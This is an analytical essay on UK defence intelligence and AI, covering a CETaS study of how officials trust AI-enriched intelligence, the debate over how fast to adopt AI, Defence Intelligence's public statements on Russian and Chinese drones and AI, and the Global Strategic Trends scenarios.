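The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute studied how officials respond to AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence that AI has helped to produce. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the Joint Intelligence Committee, commissioned the study. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a fictional threat to an election and received reports from an invented but technically plausible classifier.

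The senior officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They thought its output could justify an investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action, and they wanted support from sources that people could interpret. They also questioned AI output much harder than officials usually question other intelligence.

The distinction between events and causes is sensible. Software might show that a thousand accounts posted the same message within an hour, and people could check that. Someone has to rule out other explanations before saying that a foreign government organised the posts.

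But the exercise provides only modest evidence about trust in AI. It had just 16 participants, who knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that got the same findings from a human source, so the officials may have been reacting partly to weak evidence rather than to AI. The exercise also took place in January 2024, and both the models and people's familiarity with them have changed a great deal since.

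The finding about knowledge may hold for longer, because better software alone won't fix a lack of understanding. Participants who understood the technology led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant said they knew so little about AI that they "didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. They asked PHIA to write guidance with standard terms for the limits of AI evidence and a threshold for telling readers that AI was involved. The others were:

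- Keep the main report readable for non-specialists, with technical detail on request.
- Have the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy work out what training analysts need.
- Train decision-makers and their staff in the basics of AI.
- Offer short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that rest on AI.
- Create a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems, with PHIA helping to set its principles.

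Most interviewees thought that a final report usually needs to state only that AI contributed, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the AI's errors. Too much detail about a tool might even lead readers to give it extra weight. A reasonable threshold would be to tell readers when the judgement would change if the AI output were wrong.

Hughes and colleagues also propose that analysts simplify the technical information by reducing a model's many measurements to its accuracy and past consistency, then combining these in one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help analysts choose both the yardstick term and the wording of the confidence statement.

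Ministers need something simple, but analysts should not combine accuracy and consistency into a single rating so early. Accuracy affects how probable the judgement is, but only together with an estimate of how common the object is. Poor consistency is mainly a reason for lower confidence. Using a single rating to set both likelihood and confidence could bring back the confusion between the two that researchers found in old American estimates.

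### How fast to adopt it

In a June 2026 letter, the ministry's leaders argue that Britain will lose its operational advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. One of the new taskforce's four priorities is to use AI to combine intelligence from many sources for operational decisions and predictive analysis. When the Defence Committee published its report, Lewell-Buck similarly said that the UK "must move fast to avoid falling behind", according to WiredGov's *Defence Committee* (2025).

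PHIA's standards require analysis to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that refusing to use AI breaches those standards if AI can demonstrably find things that other methods miss. They argue that refusing could even mean failing to warn ministers of a threat. In a foreword to the study, the heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that without AI, analysts "risk drowning in data".

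Much of the case for caution comes from the same study. Machine learning models often get worse as conditions diverge from their training data, and a military opponent has good reason to cause such changes. If a biased model guides what the agencies collect next, the new data will share its bias and make the model more confident in its errors. An analyst who sees an alarming AI result early may stick to it even after other evidence contradicts it. Checking results by hand could also take so long that the AI saves no time.

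Hugh Woodward of the Defence AI Centre told Defence and Security that carelessness would slow the adoption of AI because the ministry would lose the trust of users and the public. Woodward said the centre's default was people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

The case for speed is strong where nobody would otherwise look at the material. Even a mediocre sorting tool can help there, provided that analysts sample what it rejects. The case is weaker for predictions, because errors are harder to spot and the results may go straight into a decision. More capable models will not remove every delay, because the Ministry of Defence runs hundreds of separate IT systems, and fitting AI into each one takes considerable investigation and sometimes a lot of money.

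The June 2026 letter also commits the Ministry of Defence to exploring, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate quickly "any model, from any supplier for any task". Such an evaluation could measure how often a classifier mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but not how many launchers or decoys are at a particular base. Hughes and colleagues were therefore right to want separate approval each time an organisation applies a system to a specific problem, as well as general accreditation.

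## What the ministry says in public about adversary AI and the long-term future

DI publishes much more about Russian drones than about Russian or Chinese AI. Its analysts attach probability terms to their claims about drones in Ukraine, but when its chiefs mention AI in speeches, they usually spend only a sentence or two on it and give no probability. The ministry's futures staff, not DI, produce its best-known public work on the distant future, *Global Strategic Trends* (GST).

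| Date | Who | Statement | Probability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Jim Hockenhull, then CDI | Adversaries have invested in AI and machine learning | None |
| May 2023 | Adrian Bird, then CDI | AI will speed up decisions in future wars | None |
| November 2023 | Intelligence Update | Lancet drones are among Russia's most effective new capabilities | Highly likely |
| December 2024 | Bird | Given advances in AI and other fields, the UK should not assume an overriding technological advantage | None |
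| November 2025 | Intelligence Update | Russia aims to saturate Ukraine's air defences | Almost certain |
| November 2026 | Matthew Jones, CDI | AI-driven cyber-attacks are rising exponentially | None |

### Russia: drones and targeting

DI's judgement on the Lancet drone concerns its effectiveness, not AI. An operator flies the drone over enemy territory, waits for someone to identify a target, and then dives the drone into it. Russia often sends a second type of drone to spot targets. Ukrinform's *Russia uses Lancets to attack priority targets* reports that DI called it "highly likely" that Lancets were among the most effective new weapons of the past year. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deploy Lancet drones for strikes on Ukraine's artillery* (2023) covers the same Update but uses "likely". On the yardstick, that change lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%.

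Another Update, reported by The Jerusalem Post, dealt with targeting. Russia had started flying cheap surveillance drones alongside its missile barrages, and DI thought it "highly likely" that the aim was to learn sooner what the missiles had hit. DI added that air defences can easily shoot down such slow drones. Better cameras over the target would explain faster damage assessment without any AI.

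Recent Updates mostly report numbers. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2024, according to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026). DI also explains small monthly changes, but the probability terms it uses for these explanations look too strong. It said bad weather "almost certainly" caused December's fall from 5,400 launches to 5,100. Two months earlier, in Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 8 November 2025* (2025), it had judged it "highly likely" that weather explained a fall from 5,500 to 5,300, which is less than 4%. Changes in production, stocks or Russian plans could each move the total by that much, so "likely" would have been enough unless DI has secret evidence about the cause.

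Independent evidence suggests that numbers have so far mattered more than AI. In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described a race between Russia and Ukraine to build drones that use AI for targeting and battlefield analysis. Neither side was yet using them at scale, according to a summary of the finding in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

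That was 18 months ago. A newer account, Noah Sylvia's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by RUSI in November 2026, draws on observations and conversations from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones and sensors often use AI to recognise and track objects in video, or to navigate when satellite signals fail, but seldom for anything broader. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory engage drones by themselves, but their crews nearly always aim them by remote control because the models lack good training data. Russia keeps changing its drones, which makes the data problem worse.

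Sylvia writes about Ukraine's forces, and Russia's could be further ahead. But Russia's forces seem more likely to face much the same shortage of data, since Ukraine changes its drones too. If so, DI was right to focus publicly on the size of the barrages. The Updates don't show what DI knows in secret about Russian AI.

### Russia: influence operations

In a speech at RUSI on 30 May 2023, Bird said AI would change how people get their news, and so how governments and citizens "understand, support and resource future conflicts". Harding (2023), in *UK defence intelligence chief's drone war warning*, also quotes him as expecting digital technology to offer new ways to deceive the public and weaken a state's will.

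This has proved fairly accurate in its general direction. BBC News' *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) describes campaigns that work differently from Russian state media such as RT, which Western governments sanctioned early in the war. Sophie Williams-Dunning of RUSI told the BBC that such campaigns give Russia some plausible deniability, which makes them harder to counter.

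The size of the effect is much less certain. Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* gives figures from the European Union's diplomatic service, which counted 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 channels and websites, with Ukraine the main target. Bird's warning was about people's minds, but these figures count activity and don't show how many people changed their views.

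### China

DI has published even less on Chinese military AI, and apparently nothing specific about AI that helps Chinese commanders make decisions.

The fullest public statement on China is again Bird's, from May 2023. The Independent reported Bird as saying that China would compete more directly with the UK and would be able to disrupt supplies of key technologies and materials. *Russia remains UK's top security threat, warns intelligence chief*, published by Today in the Markets, described China's military, intelligence, space and cyber capabilities as an "increasing threat". At a briefing after Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, defence intelligence officials picked out China's ambitions in quantum computing and its hypersonic missiles, Forces News reported. In the 2026 speech, Jones described the "mind-boggling scale and pace" of the military build-up in East Asia, presumably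 meaning mostly China's.

The ministry makes no claim here about Chinese AI that is precise enough to compare with independent evidence. A useful claim would name a system, or at least a task for AI, and give a date by which Chinese forces would rely on it.

Bird made two formal judgements in 2023, each introduced with "we assess". The first was that Russia would remain the greatest threat to the UK mainland out to 2030, and the second was that China would present the greatest challenge to the UK's overseas interests and economic security in 2030. Harding combined them, as if China would replace Russia as Britain's main threat in that year. But the judgements concern different things, so both could be true. Neither meets the official standard for a judgement, because Bird gave no verbal probability. A speech isn't an intelligence report, but the phrase "we assess" encourages people to treat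 it as one.

### An "exponential" rise in cyber-attacks

In *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, delivered on 20 November 2026, Jones (2026) listed "the exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks" among the threats facing Britain, alongside the war in Ukraine.

The word "exponential" is imprecise here, because it describes any growth by a constant proportion, whether attacks double every month or rise by 2% a year. Jones presumably meant that they are rising very fast, but he gave no figure and named no country. He also didn't explain what makes an attack "AI driven", which could mean anything from a model that finds and exploits a flaw by itself to a criminal who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

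Other officials share the general worry. Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in spring 2026 that Russia, China, Iran and other hostile states were behind the most serious cyber-attacks on Britain, according to Arab News' *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*. His warning supports the claim that the threat is serious, but it doesn't show how fast attacks are increasing or how much of the increase is due to AI.

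Press coverage focused on other parts of the speech. *Defence spy-catchers helped arrest US soldier, says chief* (Allison, 2026) concentrated on counter-intelligence and on a new, secret capability for finding targets, due to start work that month. Newpost's *Τρίτος Παγκόσμιος Πόλεμος* (2026), a Greek report, led with Russia. Jones was fairly sure that Moscow was not actively seeking a war with NATO, and his greatest fear was a serious miscalculation. He cited a drone attack on Leipzig airport and attacks on merchant ships in the Black Sea as examples of dangerous behaviour. Russia's intentions are about as hard to observe as anything in intelligence, yet Jones told the audience how confident he was about them and what worried him, while on AI he offered only an adjective.

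The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has gone further than DI's chiefs in warning about AI itself. At a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026, she called the peril from AI real and said mechanisms were urgently needed to stop its capabilities surging beyond human control, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). In their public remarks, Hockenhull, Bird and Jones treat AI as something that adversaries use or that DI needs.

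### Hockenhull and Bird on intelligence and technology

Hockenhull and Bird have both warned that Britain can't count on better technology. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face*, Hockenhull spoke in 2020 of adversaries who combined new technologies with older techniques of influence. Bird gave the warning more bluntly in 2023 and again in a lecture for DI's 60th anniversary, which RUSI's *UK Defence Intelligence at 60* (2024) dates to 12 December 2024. RUSI reported that in the lecture he proposed investing in automating the analysis of very large volumes of data. In 2023 he also warned that advanced armed forces would lose their monopoly on advanced weapons, and that extremist groups would be able to buy cheap and stealthy ones.

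Hockenhull's most distinctive views are about using intelligence in public. He ran DI from December 2018 to May 2022 and decided to publish Russia's invasion plan. In The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, an interview he gave after leaving the Army in 2026, he recalls that almost nobody in government liked the idea, but Ben Wallace, then the defence secretary, backed it. The aim was to get the truth out before Russian falsehoods took hold. A small team then worked through classified products to decide what DI could release without exposing its sources.

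Hockenhull still thinks that officials keep too much secret. He argues that the public has to pay for defence with money that could go to schools and hospitals, and largely has to take the threat on trust. His criticism fits Jones's sentence on cyber-attacks, which the public largely has to take on trust.

Hockenhull is also frank in the interview about what DI got wrong. DI knew that Russia planned to take Kyiv in five to seven days, but it knew much less about how Ukraine meant to fight. About a week before the invasion, its analysts listed Russia's weaknesses, including poor logistics, awkward command arrangements, doubtful morale and badly trained conscripts. Hockenhull says they didn't imagine that Russia would "fall over all of them simultaneously".

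Analysts easily make this mistake when they consider problems one at a time. One failure makes the next more probable. A column that stalls for lack of fuel becomes an easier target, its soldiers lose heart, and its commanders have to improvise. If the weaknesses had been independent, it would have been very improbable for all of them to strike together.

Hockenhull also points out that when people act on intelligence, they change what happens, so a successful warning can look wrong. This complicates any attempt to score DI. For example, if DI judged an attack "highly likely" and the enemy called it off because the defenders moved their aircraft in response to the warning, a scorer would mark the judgement as a miss.

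He is right about this, though analysts could use the same argument to excuse any number of false alarms. They can partly address this by writing down beforehand what action would probably prevent the event. The scorer can then set the judgement aside if someone takes that action, but should count it as a miss if nobody does and the event still doesn't happen.

### Global Strategic Trends

*Global Strategic Trends* looks much further ahead than Defence Intelligence usually does in public. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's in-house think tank, has produced the series since 2003. The seventh edition, published in September 2024, covers the period to 2055. Its findings are not official policy, and the programme starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible", according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the study (*Global Strategic Trends*,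 2024).

The futures staff identify six drivers of change:

- global power competition
- demographic pressures
- climate change and pressure on the environment
- technological advances and connectivity
- economic transformation and the energy transition
- inequality and pressure on governance

Twenty-two trends fall under these. The staff charted each one by its possible impact on global security and its uncertainty, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also mapped how strongly each trend affects the others and found that nearly all are connected, which is why they distrust simple extrapolation. A trend that looks steady by itself may change when another affects it.

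*Global Strategic Trends* ends with five scenarios, which the ministry's web page for the study describes as "hypothetical pathways into a future world order". They are meant to stop planners from assuming a future that fits what they already believe.

The staff are less consistent about prediction than their premise suggests. All 22 trends contain the word "will", and they include flat forecasts that the average age of the world's population will increase, that geopolitical competition will slow global trade, and that political and social polarisation will increase. The first is about as safe as a forecast can be and the third is far more doubtful, but both are worded with equal certainty. Only the chart shows that the staff consider some trends more secure than others.

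Terms from the yardstick also appear in the text, but they don't serve the same purpose there. The staff write that the balance of power "will almost certainly change" by 2055. Some change is practically guaranteed over three decades, and they don't say how much would count, so no outcome could prove them wrong. They also call the United States "likely" to remain one of the world's most powerful states. That sounds oddly cautious if "likely" has its official meaning, because it leaves a 25–45% chance that the country won't.

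### What the futures staff expected of AI

One of the 22 trends is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". Another is that companies and states will compete harder for a technological edge. The description of the technology driver lists eight things that are growing exponentially, including sensors, data and storage, with AI last. The staff thought that how people and governments adapt might be a more important uncertainty than what the machines can do.

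Both trends look right so far, but they would look right at almost any speed of change. Twenty-one months later, the Ministry of Defence wrote in its June 2026 letter to staff that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. It added that, on some predictions, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. The ministry was arguing for adopting AI quickly, so it had a reason to stress speed, and "capabilities" could refer to several measures. Even so, a planner in 2024 who read only that dependence on AI would increase could not tell whether to prepare for a slow change over 30 years or a drastic one within three.

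Extrapolating the letter's figure would be no better. Doubling every four months until 2055 means more than 80 doublings, a factor of over a million billion billion, and nobody can say what that would mean in practice. The rate has to change at some point, but nobody knows when, and the timing matters more to the armed forces of 2055 than most of what can be measured today. Scenarios are useful for this kind of question.

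### Judgements and scenarios

To take an invented example, DI might judge it likely that by 2030 Chinese brigade headquarters will routinely use AI to draft orders. Someone could check this in 2030, if the evidence is available. Checking enough such judgements would show how well calibrated DI is.

A scenario on the same subject might suppose that in 2050 AI drafts the orders of every large army, and then work out what follows for a country that buys its models abroad. Its purpose would be to test whether Britain's present plans would still make sense in that case, not to predict that it will happen.

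Treating a scenario as a forecast is a tempting mistake. If a scenario has five independent features, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance of all five is about 17% (0.7⁵). Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less probable. A set of scenarios also doesn't have to cover every possibility, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

The case for scenarios is strongest where probabilities would be mostly guesswork. An analyst can estimate Russia's missile stocks next spring from evidence, but has very little evidence about the balance of power in 2055. The ministry still has to decide now on ships and bases that may last until then. Using scenarios, it can at least avoid a plan that would fail in all but one of them.

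Scenarios can help in the short term too. Before the 2022 invasion, DI could have worked through a scenario in which all of Russia's weaknesses struck together in perhaps an afternoon. Its analysts would not have had to think it probable, only to ask what a stalled invasion would look like and what Ukraine would need in the second month.

The main objection to the scenarios is that nobody can score them. If the future turns out differently, the futures staff can fairly reply that they never predicted anything, but they also get no feedback. After more than 20 years and seven editions, nobody can tell from the scenarios whether the staff have improved, or whether their scenarios are better than those a well-read novelist would write. Checking whether real events fell outside all five pathways is a weak test, because five broad enough pathways will cover almost anything.

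This is a serious drawback, though the ministry could reduce it without giving up scenarios. It could score the 22 trends, most of which need only a measure, a date and a probability. It could also make more use of the sixth edition's "watchpoints", which the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK* (2018) mentions alongside the plausible futures. If these are signs that one future is becoming more probable than another, DI's analysts could estimate the probability of each sign appearing within, say, three years, and then check their estimates against what happened.

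The signs would need to be chosen carefully. In his Cambridge speech, Jones described Operation RYAN in the early 1980s, when KGB officers in London counted the lights left on late at the Ministry of Defence, believing that more lights meant a strike on the Soviet Union was more likely. Jones doubted that this was ever a good indicator, and said that he now often works late in the same building. A sign is only worth watching if it appears more often before the event than at other times, and officials work late for many reasons.
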